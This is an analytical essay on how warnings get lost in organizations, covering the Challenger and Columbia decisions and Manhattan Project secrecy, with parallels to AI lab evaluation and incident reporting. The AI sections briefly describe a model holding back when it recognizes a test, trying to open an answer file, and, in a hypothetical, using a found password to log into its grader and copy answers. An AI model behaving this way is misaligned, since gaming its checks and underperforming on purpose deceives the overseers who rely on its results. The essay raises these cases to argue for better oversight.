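On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol engineers learned that the temperature in Florida would fall far below anything the boosters had flown in. They told Allan McDonald, the company's representative at the launch site, and he arranged a telephone conference with Marshall for 5.45 p.m.

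Two Marshall managers understood this first call differently. Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle office, heard Thiokol recommend a delay. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard only that Thiokol was raising questions for the right people to look into. Lovingood advised Reinartz to alert Aldrich, but Reinartz didn't. Reinartz later confirmed to a commissioner that he was the person who had decided not to take the matter to Level II.

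The second conference began at 8.45 p.m., with 34 people in Utah, Alabama and Florida. Thiokol's engineers presented their charts, and Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching if the O-rings were below 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, who knew the seals best, explained that cold rubber would be slower to close the gap. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he could not. Somebody pointed out that gas had also passed the rings on a flight at 75°F.

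Mulloy disputed the engineers' reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, said he could not recommend launching, then asked for five minutes to talk privately.

The private discussion lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they concluded that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said the company had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager then decided to recommend the launch. Lund later testified that he had always had to prove to Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night he was trying to prove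 they would fail, and could not.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Vaughan notes that, because of the mute button, the people in Florida and Alabama did not know that the engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that people at the other sites had expected the launch to be cancelled. McDonald, in Florida, went on arguing for a delay after the conference ended.

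Half an hour later, Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich. They told him bad weather at sea might prevent the ships from recovering the spent boosters, and they briefly discussed ice on the launch pad. They did not mention the O-rings or the two-hour argument they had just finished.

At about 5 a.m. they told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the temperature and had at first recommended not launching below 53°F, but that Thiokol and Marshall now agreed there was no problem. Lucas also saw a fax of the final recommendation with Kilminster's signature. He did not tell Moore or Aldrich, because he did not report to them on launches and because he believed the issue was resolved.

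NASA launched Challenger at 11.38 a.m., with the O-rings at an estimated 31°F (−1°C). Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the launch site later told the commission's chairman that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch.

### Two estimates of the same risk

Feynman found a similar gap in estimates of how often a shuttle would be lost. Working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. Over the whole program, NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights.

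Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would cause a failure. NASA's management again claimed 1 in 100,000, while Marshall's engineers, who reported to those managers, estimated 1 in 300. But engineers at the company that made the engines said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. An employer's interests seem to matter as well as rank, since the manufacturer's engineers were much more optimistic than Marshall's.

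Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. They may have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect their funding, or they may have believed the figure, which would show "an almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. Filtering explains only the second possibility. Even then, the managers based the figure on "engineering judgment", which they argued NASA's record with crewed flight justified using in place of statistics, and not on a softened summary of the engineers' figures. They could read the reports they received without having to compare their judgment with that of their engineers.

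### The commission's reading and Vaughan's

The commission blamed a flawed process that let safety problems "bypass key Shuttle managers". It criticized Marshall's management for trying to contain serious problems instead of passing them on, and concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. Aldrich listed five failures of communication or organization behind the launch decision. The commission placed four of them within NASA's safety programme, including poor trend analysis and weak rules for reporting problems.

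Vaughan accepts that the people at the top did not know, but denies that Mulloy and Reinartz broke any rules by not telling them. Mulloy testified that the O-rings were a Level III matter, that the cold violated none of the formal launch criteria, and that his office settled many problems that never reached Aldrich or Moore. The disagreement matters because NASA could respond to broken rules by enforcing them, but it would need to rewrite rules that led to this result when people followed them.

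The evidence about the night itself favours Vaughan's account. Aldrich agreed that the rules required managers to report critical problems to Levels II and I, and he concluded that Marshall's booster managers had not considered this one critical. The rule therefore left the decision to report with people who had already accepted the risk. Still, Reinartz had a choice, since Lovingood worked under the same rules and thought Aldrich should know.

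The commission has the stronger case on the launch constraint. It cites a NASA requirement that managers take launch constraints to Level II, which Marshall did not do. But the commission is not entirely consistent, because another chapter of its report finds that no system required every level of management to consider constraints and waivers.

### Would fuller reports have stopped the launch?

The commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known of the recommendation, and Lucas said he would have objected if he had known how many engineers were opposed. Both testified after the accident had killed seven people, when few officials would have said anything else.

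Officials' actions before the accident are better evidence, and they are less encouraging. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters in detail on every known case of O-ring erosion. They reported that if the first ring in a joint between segments leaked, the second might not seal, but they also recommended that flights continue while engineers worked on a solution. NASA kept flying. In its own 1986 inquiry, the House Committee on Science and Technology concluded, in a passage quoted by Vaughan, that readiness reviews could not be expected to stop a flight over a design flaw that project managers had already judged an acceptable risk.

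Another warning did reach Aldrich on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, the company that built the shuttle's orbiter, told him at a 9 a.m. meeting that it could not assure him it was safe to fly with so much ice on the launch pad. NASA's engineers had calculated that the ice would not hit the craft, and Aldrich went ahead. Ice did not cause the accident, and the commission found Rockwell's wording ambiguous. But the episode shows that Level II proceeded despite a contractor's doubt when the contractor had no figures to support it and NASA's engineers had figures against it.

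Thiokol's first recommendation was much plainer, since it gave a minimum temperature for launch. If Reinartz had called Aldrich between the two conferences, he could have reported that the contractor wanted a delay, and Aldrich would have had to decide whether to let the countdown continue. After 11 p.m. the same call would have had far less effect, because Reinartz could have reported only that Thiokol had raised a concern and withdrawn it. Lucas heard roughly that at 5 a.m. and did nothing.

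Even a complete account of the conference would have lacked the most persuasive evidence, because nobody had compared the temperatures of damaged and undamaged flights before the launch. The managers looked only at flights with damaged O-rings, and among those they saw no connection with temperature. After the accident, the commission's staff included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights with O-rings at 63°F (17°C) or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F (19°C) or above.

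A direct message that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch would therefore probably have postponed it to a warmer day. But fuller reports during 1985 would probably not have grounded the shuttle, because the people who wrote them had already concluded it was safe to fly.

### Summary reports in AI labs

AI labs have an equivalent in the reports that pass an evaluation team's findings up to the people who approve a model. The team's raw results are scores, logs and transcripts of what the model did. At OpenAI, staff condense them into the capabilities report, and the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on that report. Each step can remove doubt in the way March and Simon described.

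Suppose an evaluation team gives a model twenty tasks that would help someone build a weapon, and the model fails them all. The team may report that the model lacks the ability. But if the attempts are independent, a model with a 14% chance of success on each task would still fail all twenty about one time in twenty. The team may also suspect that better instructions would have raised the score, or that the model recognized the test and held back. A reader who sees only the conclusion cannot take any of this into account.

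If the same model also tried to open the file containing the correct answers, the team might leave that out of a report about weapons as irrelevant. The advisory group would then read an accurate report that omitted the most worrying thing the model did, much as NASA headquarters heard that a flight with eroded O-rings had produced no anomalies.

Reviewers at a lab can open the original transcripts right away, whereas reviewers at NASA had to wait for boosters to be recovered from the sea. But an evaluation can produce thousands of transcripts, so reviewers need someone to tell them which ones to read. For training runs, whoever writes the dissent report OpenAI has proposed could do this. Lucas had no such report from Boisjoly at 5 a.m., though he did have Kilminster's signed recommendation.

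## How warnings get lost between specialist teams

A warning can also get lost between teams of similar rank. The team that receives it may not be able to interpret it, or may think another team is responsible for it. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows this better than Challenger does, because the danger was hardly hidden. The day after launch, the engineers who spotted debris hitting the shuttle emailed a video of the strike to hundreds of people at NASA.

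### The foam strike and the team that nobody led

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003 with seven astronauts aboard. About 82 seconds later, a block of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing at roughly 500 mph (800 km/h). The block was 21 to 27 inches long and 12 to 18 inches wide (about 60 by 40 cm), according to NASA's teaching case *Columbia's Last Mission* (2013). Foam had hit shuttles since the first flight, but nobody had seen such a large piece hit so late in the ascent.

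NASA's photo analysts found the strike on film the next day. None of the cameras gave a clear view of the impact, and one was out of focus because NASA had not maintained its lens properly. The analysts' chairman, Bob Page, therefore asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit.

Engineers at United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, classified the strike as "out-of-family", NASA's term for an event outside previous experience or the expected range. Under NASA's rules, this should have led to a Tiger Team, which has defined duties and is led by programme managers. Instead, engineers from NASA, United Space Alliance and Boeing formed a Debris Assessment Team, which had no such standing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes them as the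 right engineers working on the problem at the right time, but in "organizational limbo". The only guidance the programme gave them was a deadline of 24 January.

On the afternoon of 17 January, before anyone had analysed the strike, senior managers indicated that it posed no safety problem and could wait until after the holiday weekend. Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

### A model outside its limits

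Fragile tiles protected the underside of the wing from the heat of re-entry, and panels of reinforced carbon protected its leading edge. Boeing estimated the damage to the tiles with a formula called Crater, which engineers had calibrated on debris of up to 3 cubic inches (about 50 cm³). The foam was about 400 times larger than that, and the team thought at the time that it might be 640 times larger. The foam's speed and density were within Crater's tested range.

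Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the wing's aluminium frame. The team discounted this result, partly because Crater did not account for the tile's dense lower layer. Engineers also called Crater "conservative" because it had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris, but nobody knew whether it would do the same for a block of foam the size of a large cooler.

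The people most likely to raise this objection were a Boeing group in Huntington Beach, California, which had run or supervised Crater analyses until that month. Boeing had just moved the work to Houston, where the engineer who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it in this case. Nobody consulted the California group about this use of Crater. NASA had predicted in October 2002 that moving Boeing's work would increase the risk to shuttle missions until the end of 2003.

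The carbon panels got less attention, even though the foam had hit the wing around them. A similar formula, calibrated on ice, suggested that debris striking a panel at more than 15 degrees would break through. The team considered fifteen possible impacts, only one of which was on the panels, at an angle of 21 degrees. The engineers judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice, but some were uncomfortable with that reasoning.

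### Three requests for images

The team needed to know where the foam had struck, which only a photograph could show. By 21 January, three people had asked for images, each through a different route.

| Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bob Page, for the photo analysts | Wayne Hale, in person, 17 January | Hale contacted the military on 22 January; NASA withdrew the request the same morning |
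| Bob White, a United Space Alliance manager whose staff were on the assessment team | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle systems integration, by phone, 21 January | Austin asked a military office what it would take, but called this information gathering |
| Rodney Rocha, the assessment team's NASA co-chair | Paul Shack, a manager in NASA's engineering directorate, by email, 21 January | Shack passed on word the next day that the programme was not seeking outside help |

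Within an hour of Hale's call on 22 January, the US Strategic Command was looking for ways to photograph the shuttle. Austin then told Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight. The Board concluded that Ham probably asked Austin who wanted the images and then called several other managers to check whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. None did, and NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham never asked the assessment team that was analysing the strike, and later said publicly that she had not known it wanted images.

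The managers gave other reasons for not seeking images. Turning the shuttle to expose the wing would interrupt experiments, and Ham believed nothing could be done even if the images showed damage. Managers also doubted the images would be sharp enough. But nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what the military's cameras could do, and the Board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out.

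The assessment team took the refusal as a final reply to their own request, although it was partly a reply to Hale's. A United Space Alliance manager had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only for a "mandatory need". When investigators later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. The team needed the images to find out whether the wing was dangerously damaged, but had to show that the damage was dangerous to get them.

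Rocha had sent the team's request through his own engineering managers because no one from the programme was directing the team, so programme managers saw it as something the engineers would like to have, with no bearing on the flight. After the refusal, he drafted an email calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He told investigators he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

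NASA's safety staff could have provided another route. A safety manager at headquarters raised the question of images with two colleagues on 22 January. One said he had been told that the strike was "in-family", the opposite of the contractor's classification. The other, NASA's most senior safety official, left the matter to the shuttle managers.

### The briefing slide

At 7 a.m. on 24 January, the assessment team's contractors briefed Don McCormack, who managed the engineers supporting the mission. So many engineers came that some stood in the hallway. The briefing covered five damage scenarios and relied on slides from Boeing, one of which became notorious after the accident.

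The Boeing slide was titled "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", which a manager could easily read as reassurance about Columbia's tiles. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information whose analysis the Board printed, pointed out that the title referred only to the choice of test models. He suggested "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models" instead. Beneath the title were eleven short sentences on six levels of importance. The most important fact, that the foam's volume was 1,920 cubic inches against 3 in the tests, came at the bottom. The slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times, with meanings ranging from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill the crew.

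An hour later McCormack summarized the 40-minute briefing for Ham's team in three minutes, without the slides. The transcript in *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, Spaceflight Now's reprint of the Board's account, shows that he mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the size of the debris, the place it hit and the angle. He also said the analysis showed no burn-through. Ham asked whether that meant only replacing tiles after landing, and he agreed. The strike does not appear in the official minutes.

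The slide's layout explains only part of this, since McCormack passed on the main doubts aloud and nobody asked about them. The day before, the engineers had also discussed adding a slide to say that they still wanted images, but had dropped the idea.

### What the engineers knew and what the managers needed

The engineers knew mainly how uncertain their analysis was. They could not say where the foam had hit, and they had used Crater far outside its tested range. To act, the managers needed to know whether there was a requirement for images, and whether the strike was a "safety-of-flight" issue or a repair to make before the next launch. To answer in these terms, the engineers had to report "no burn-through" and leave out that the result came from a tool they could not vouch for at this size.

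NASA's standards of evidence also put engineers with doubts at a disadvantage. At a public hearing that Vaughan quotes, Board member Sheila Widnall observed that NASA's engineers had to support a concern with numbers, which people worried about an uncertain situation do not have. NASA usually required proof that a flight was safe, but it had come to require proof that a flight was unsafe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal the night before Challenger's launch.

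The managers were less strict with an opinion they welcomed. Calvin Schomburg, a tile expert with close ties to the programme's managers, told them that any damage would only need repairs and that images were unnecessary. He was not an expert on the carbon panels, but the managers did not distinguish carefully between the two materials, so they applied his confidence about the tiles to the panels as well.

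Ham did receive a general warning. On 22 January she asked by email whether they could say that lost foam could never endanger the shuttle. Austin replied "NO" and listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. She therefore knew that foam could be dangerous, but she apparently didn't know that the team studying this strike wanted a photograph to be sure. The Board attributes managers' ignorance partly to "their not asking or listening", so this case involves both structural secrecy and poor leadership.

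The engineers also had no clear warning to deliver. On 26 January Rocha accepted the completed analysis after speaking to Boeing's specialists, and the next day he and several colleagues told a manager that they agreed there was no safety-of-flight issue, though they still wanted the images. If they had had a direct line to Ham, they would probably have given her a reassuring conclusion and asked for images to check it.

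Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February, when hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry.

### Why the reforms after Challenger did not help

NASA introduced the "in-family" and "out-of-family" categories as a reform after Challenger so that new and serious problems would get more attention, which meant that familiar ones got less. In-family problems were those NASA had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood", but programme managers could also approve a known fault as in-family. Foam strikes became familiar in this way, although nobody had tested what a large piece of foam would do to a carbon panel.

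In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the strike as less serious than an anomaly, set the deadline for corrective action after the next launch, and then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's launch. NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if managers had declared them anomalies, so anyone searching it for a trend would have undercounted them.

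No office was consistently responsible for the foam that broke off the space shuttle's tank. One office managed the tank and another managed the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew. The office meant to integrate the shuttle's systems covered everything except the orbiter, and the orbiter office usually sent nobody to its control board. The Board found that responsibility for foam had passed between the orbiter and tank offices, and that some losses were never classed as anomalies. From 2001 the programme also stopped requiring Boeing to analyse hazards to the shuttle as a whole. Each office could therefore do its own work properly without anyone having to study how one component might affect another.

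Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the Challenger teleconference. In 2003, safety staff attended the Columbia meetings but mostly listened and agreed, and they depended on the shuttle programme for funding. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board responded by recommending an independent engineering authority.

In the same period, NASA managers stopped launches, sometimes for months, to deal with cracked parts and faulty wiring that could obviously lead to the loss of a shuttle. Carelessness throughout NASA therefore does not explain the missed warnings, since the agency could act on a warning that fell into the right category.

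Schedule pressure is harder to assess. When Vaughan testified to the Board in April 2003, she had found evidence that it directly affected the decisions about Challenger, but not those about Columbia. The Board's final report gives it more weight. Ham was due to help manage the next launch, and finding that foam was dangerous would have delayed it. She therefore had a conflict of interest, but that alone doesn't show that it changed her judgment.

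### One event, several teams at an AI lab

AI labs also divide work among specialist teams, and a single event can concern several of them. Suppose developers are training a model to repair software. An engineer notices in the logs that the model found a password in a configuration file, used it to log in to the server that grades its work, and copied the expected answers.

The security team treats this as a leaked password, so they change it and close the report. The training team treats it as a faulty exercise that rewards the model for doing nothing useful, so they remove the exercise and discard the scores. Alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue aims their developers did not intend, would want to know whether the model looks for ways around its controls elsewhere. To find out, they need the original log, the exercise and a list of other runs where the model had a similar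 chance. If they hear about the event a week later, the other teams may have deleted some of this evidence while doing their jobs properly.

Separate records make it harder to count how often models break into their own grading systems, because one team may file such an event under "credentials" and another under "reward errors". NASA's staff had the same difficulty with foam strikes that never entered the database.

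One such hand-off failed at OpenAI before the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, when news of the agents' messages to each other did not reach the leaders responsible for incidents in time. Under the company's incident procedure, whoever first classifies an event largely decides who hears about it. The newer automated alarms avoid this by paging three teams at once, but only for the breaches they recognize. Several teams can also receive the same page and each assume that another is dealing with it, much as NASA's senior safety official left the images to the shuttle managers. One person needs to be responsible for the report until every team has said whether it matters to them.

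A lab could also measure the problem by taking a sample of closed reports from each team, removing the labels, and asking the other teams to classify them again. If security staff had closed a report as a leaked password but alignment researchers would have paused the run over it, the lab would have found a lost warning.

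## Secrecy by design in the Manhattan Project

NASA lost warnings that nobody there wanted to stop. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945, restricted information on purpose. General Leslie Groves, the US Army engineer who ran it, tried to keep almost everyone working on the bomb from understanding more than a small part of it. His barriers did much of what he intended, but they also kept people from learning about a lethal hazard they were handling.

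### Groves's rule

Nuclear secrecy began before Groves. The historian Spencer Weart recounts that the first arguments about it centred on Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist. In 1939 Szilard and other refugees from Europe urged American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission so that Germany could not learn from their work. In 1940 the federal committee that took over the research imposed compartmentalization on its laboratories. When the Army took charge in 1942, it extended the practice to virtually everything the project did, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*.

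The Army's regulations allowed people to have only the secret information their jobs required. Staff worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), Groves called this "the very heart of security", and wrote that each man should also get all the information his job did require. The rule applied regardless of rank and covered members of Congress, military officers and the executive branch.

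The Manhattan Project enforced secrecy by dividing up information, work and access. Engineers received plant blueprints in pieces, so that no one could work out what the whole plant was for. Suppliers could not make and assemble the same item in one place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several firms. The main sites were far apart: Oak Ridge in Tennessee enriched uranium, Hanford in Washington State made plutonium, a laboratory in Chicago worked on reactors, and Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between them without General Groves's permission. At Los Alamos, the colour of a badge showed which areas its wearer could enter.

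Most workers did not know what their plant made. Bill Wilcox, a young chemist who arrived at Oak Ridge in October 1943, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)* that he handled uranium under the code name "Tuballoy" and under threat of imprisonment. At the plant that separated uranium with magnets, officials even gave workers a plausible but false account of the process and its product.

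Groves claimed that compartmentalization provided adequate security and made work more efficient, because people had to "stick to their knitting" instead of satisfying their curiosity. It also made him the only person who knew the whole project, so his superiors depended on what he chose to tell them. As far as Groves knew, Harry Truman had never heard of the project before he became president in April 1945. In a 1960s interview, Voices of the Manhattan Project's *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, Groves described a period when his engineers could not make a porous barrier that one of the uranium plants needed. He saw no reason to tell a superior that the work was going badly, because the problem was his to solve. He added that nobody in that superior's position should have given him so much freedom.

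### The exception at Los Alamos

Scientists at Los Alamos could discuss their work with each other more freely than those at other Manhattan Project sites. Groves first planned to run it as a military laboratory with its scientists in uniform, but he backed down after objections from many of the physicists that its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, was trying to recruit. Oppenheimer wanted physicists, chemists and engineers to talk freely because they had to solve problems that nobody could foresee. In return, he accepted strict controls on contact with the outside world.

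According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Oppenheimer had written his own rules by June 1943. Anyone could read a document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. This was more generous than Groves's test, since much information is helpful without being necessary. Oppenheimer also held a weekly colloquium, where scientists from every division heard about the laboratory's problems and progress. Groves complained that it revealed too much about the project as a whole. Oppenheimer answered that it was good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientific staff but not technicians.

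Groves tolerated the colloquium because he needed the scientists, and because isolating them on a remote mesa, with censored mail and restricted travel, made leaks less likely. Speakers could also leave out figures that would help an enemy more than a colleague.

The freedom to discuss work inside Los Alamos did not extend to other sites. Groves let Los Alamos and Chicago exchange only information that would help both laboratories, and only through named people. The agreement ruled out any discussion of production schedules, although Los Alamos needed to know when it would have enough uranium and plutonium to test its designs. During the summer of 1943, the laboratory's governing board complained that the estimates it received were vague and contradictory, and that relying on them for planning would certainly cause unnecessary delay. In November, Groves allowed Oppenheimer to visit the plants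 at Oak Ridge.

Compartmentalization also slowed some work inside Los Alamos. Richard Feynman, a young group leader who four decades later examined NASA's estimates of shuttle risk, took over a team of soldiers who fed punched cards through calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. With special permission from the security office, he told them they were working out how much energy a bomb would release. They began working nights without supervision and inventing faster methods. The team had finished three problems in the previous nine months, and it finished nine in the next three months.

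That is a ninefold increase, and Feynman credits all of it to telling the men what they were doing. The effect of telling them was probably smaller, because the team changed leaders at the same time, and the previous leader had been so absorbed in experimenting with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone. The men also learned to run several problems at once, but they invented some of the methods for this because they knew which numbers mattered. The episode therefore still counts against Groves's claim that people work better when they know only their own task.

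### The hazard at Oak Ridge

Natural uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, the kind suitable for a bomb, and Oak Ridge's job was to separate it. A uranium-235 nucleus releases about 2.5 neutrons on average when it splits, and each neutron may split another nucleus. If at least 40% of the neutrons do, the reaction sustains itself. In a lump of dry metal the neutrons travel fast and many escape, so a chain reaction takes tens of kilograms. Water slows them, and a slow neutron is several hundred times as likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus. In May 1944 physicists at Los Alamos started a small reactor, the Water Boiler, with only 565 grams of uranium-235 dissolved in water.

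Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, tells how secrecy nearly led to a disaster at Oak Ridge. The plant kept mismeasuring the uranium-235 in its samples, even with written instructions from Los Alamos, so the physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and watch. The Army refused at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place, but then gave in. At the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling along a tank of green uranium solution. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and when they said yes, he asked whether it would explode.

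Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, about 20 kilograms in Feynman's account, and had concluded that the plant was safe because it would never hold that much in one place. But they did not know that a much smaller amount could sustain a chain reaction in water.

Oppenheimer had Segrè survey the whole plant while two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much material the workers could safely put together. Robert Christy's group dealt with material in solution and Feynman's with dry powder. Christy caught pneumonia, so Feynman flew to Tennessee with both sets of results and found that the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed many boxes against a wall in one room but not the boxes stacked on the other side. Neutrons pass through walls, so the two stacks could act as a single mass.

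The physical remedies were simple. Staff could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart. The Army would have let Feynman give these instructions, but the colonel in charge did not want him to explain the physics. Feynman replied that people could not reliably follow rules they did not understand, and that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff there were fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed.

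The engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations, and they redesigned the plant. When Feynman returned months later to inspect the plans, he did not recognize a symbol on one blueprint. To find out whether it was a valve, he pointed at it and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes, found a fault, and told him he was right. Feynman could not have found the fault alone because he did not know the plant, and the engineers could not have recognized it as a danger before they knew about neutrons.

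Feynman told this story for laughs in a 1975 lecture, thirty years after the events. His account of the first visit is second-hand, because he was not with Segrè, and the dialogue throughout is a reconstruction. But other evidence supports the story's main points. The Army's regulations and its false explanation to the magnet plant's workers show that staff were unlikely to have learned the physics from anyone. The hazard was also real. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* lists an accidental chain reaction at an Oak Ridge processing plant on 16 June 1958, when wash water ran into a solution of uranyl nitrate. The reaction took 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235 in 56 litres of water, an eighth of the amount that the Army had thought dangerous.

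Feynman exaggerates when he says that the plant would have blown up. The 1958 accident involved 1.3 × 10¹⁸ fissions, which at about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules each released some 42 million joules, as much as 10 kilograms of TNT. Most of this energy emerged as heat over minutes, and the building survived. Eight workers received significant doses of radiation, and all of them survived. A worse burst could have killed the people standing next to the tank, but it would not have destroyed the town.

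According to *A Review of Criticality Accidents*, a Los Alamos compilation from 2000, the 1958 accident was the first criticality accident in an American processing plant. This is consistent with the wartime precautions having worked, but does not prove that an accident would have happened without them.

The Oak Ridge workers did not know that slow neutrons readily split uranium-235, although physicists had published this finding before the United States entered the war. The secret was what the workers were handling and why. Read literally, Groves's rule should have protected them, because a chemist needs to know what could kill him to do his job. But the officers who decided what each worker needed to know did not understand the hazard well enough to see that the chemists needed to hear about it, so deliberate barriers produced structural secrecy.

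The workers had no reason to ask the questions that would have corrected the mistake. Groves relaxed his rules when someone with influence showed that they threatened the schedule. He also put the project's needs first in July 1943, when he ordered a security clearance despite Oppenheimer's past Communist associations because he considered him essential. Segrè also got into Oak Ridge because the project needed him, in his case to correct measurements on which the bomb depended, and he found the safety problem by chance.

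### Did compartmentalization delay the bomb?

After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee that the United States could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier. He said compartmentalization had kept the project's scientists from realizing that they could produce uranium-235 in quantities large enough for bombs. Nobody had put two and two together, he said, because "the two two's were in a different compartment".

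The first test was in July 1945, so eighteen months earlier would have been January 1944. Szilard's complaint is about how long it took to recognize that a uranium bomb was practical. That recognition came before Groves took over, and independent evidence also points to delay in that period. In the summer of 1941, a British committee sent Washington a report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, visited in August to find out why the Americans had not responded. He found that Lyman Briggs, the head of the American uranium committee, had locked the British papers in his safe without showing them to the committee's members.

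This supports Szilard's diagnosis but not his figure. An earlier decision would have sped up the bomb only to the extent that the country could also have built the enrichment plants earlier, and these took years to build and start up. After 1942, the supply of uranium-235 and plutonium limited the project's pace, and freer discussion among physicists could not have increased that supply much. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, argues that Groves understood this, since he saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components.

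Others who worked under compartmentalization judged it less harshly than Szilard, though few praised it. Edward Condon, a physicist who left Los Alamos after about a month, wrote that working under it was like doing an extremely difficult job with "three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, a Nobel laureate who worked at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be strict, but said the country had paid a "stiff price" in wasted talent and lost time. The National Counterintelligence Center reports that the Americans found compartmentalization a convenient excuse for withholding information from their British allies.

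### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

By the spring of 1945 Germany was close to defeat, and some of the scientists at Chicago wanted to influence what the government did with the bomb. In January 1944 Szilard had urged Vannevar Bush, the government's chief science organizer, to speed up the work, reasoning that the public would not grasp the weapon's power, or make the sacrifices peace required, unless someone used it in the war. He had since changed his mind, and in May 1945 he and the chemist Harold Urey took their concerns to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Their warning had reached someone with influence, but Byrnes rejected it, and they left frustrated.

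In June a committee chaired by Franck wrote the Franck Report. The chemist Eugene Rabinowitch was its main drafter, and Szilard was one of the seven who signed it. The committee argued that if the United States made a surprise attack on Japan, it would lose the trust it needed to prevent a nuclear arms race, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb on a desert or barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war.

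It is uncertain whether Stimson ever read it, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Interim Committee, which advised Stimson and the president on atomic policy, had already recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Its scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer, concluded on 16 June that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Rabinowitch remembered feeling that "a kind of soundproof wall" surrounded the Chicago scientists, who could write or talk to people in Washington but never got a reaction.

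The Franck committee's report may have been lost, but its proposal for a demonstration was not new to the officials above the committee. Members of the Interim Committee had already discussed a demonstration on 31 May, and the scientific advisers considered one before rejecting it. The officials therefore overruled the warning rather than missed it, whatever happened to the document.

Szilard's petition is a clearer case of a document that never reached its intended reader. Seventy Chicago scientists signed the final version, dated 17 July 1945. It asked the president not to use atomic bombs unless the terms to be imposed on Japan had been made public and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. Szilard gave it to Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Compton sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Army officer in charge of the project's sites, and Nichols sent it to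 Groves. Groves did not pass it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it, according to the Nuclear Museum.

On 4 July 1945, while Szilard was circulating an early version of his petition, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser looking for evidence he could use against Szilard (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*). Groves had reason to want the petition to arrive too late, and his handling of it looks like deliberate obstruction. But compartmentalization had already weakened the petition, because people who did not know they were making a bomb could not sign it.

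The signatories also knew very little of what the president knew. They had not seen the intercepted Japanese diplomatic messages, which in July showed Tokyo asking Moscow to help end the war but refusing unconditional surrender. They did not know that Stalin had secretly promised to attack Japan, that the Army planned to invade in November, or that Truman was about to publish surrender terms. The Allies issued those terms in the Potsdam Declaration on 26 July, and Japan's prime minister dismissed them two days later. Formally, this met most of the petition's condition before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August, although the declaration didn't mention the atomic bomb or what would happen to the emperor.

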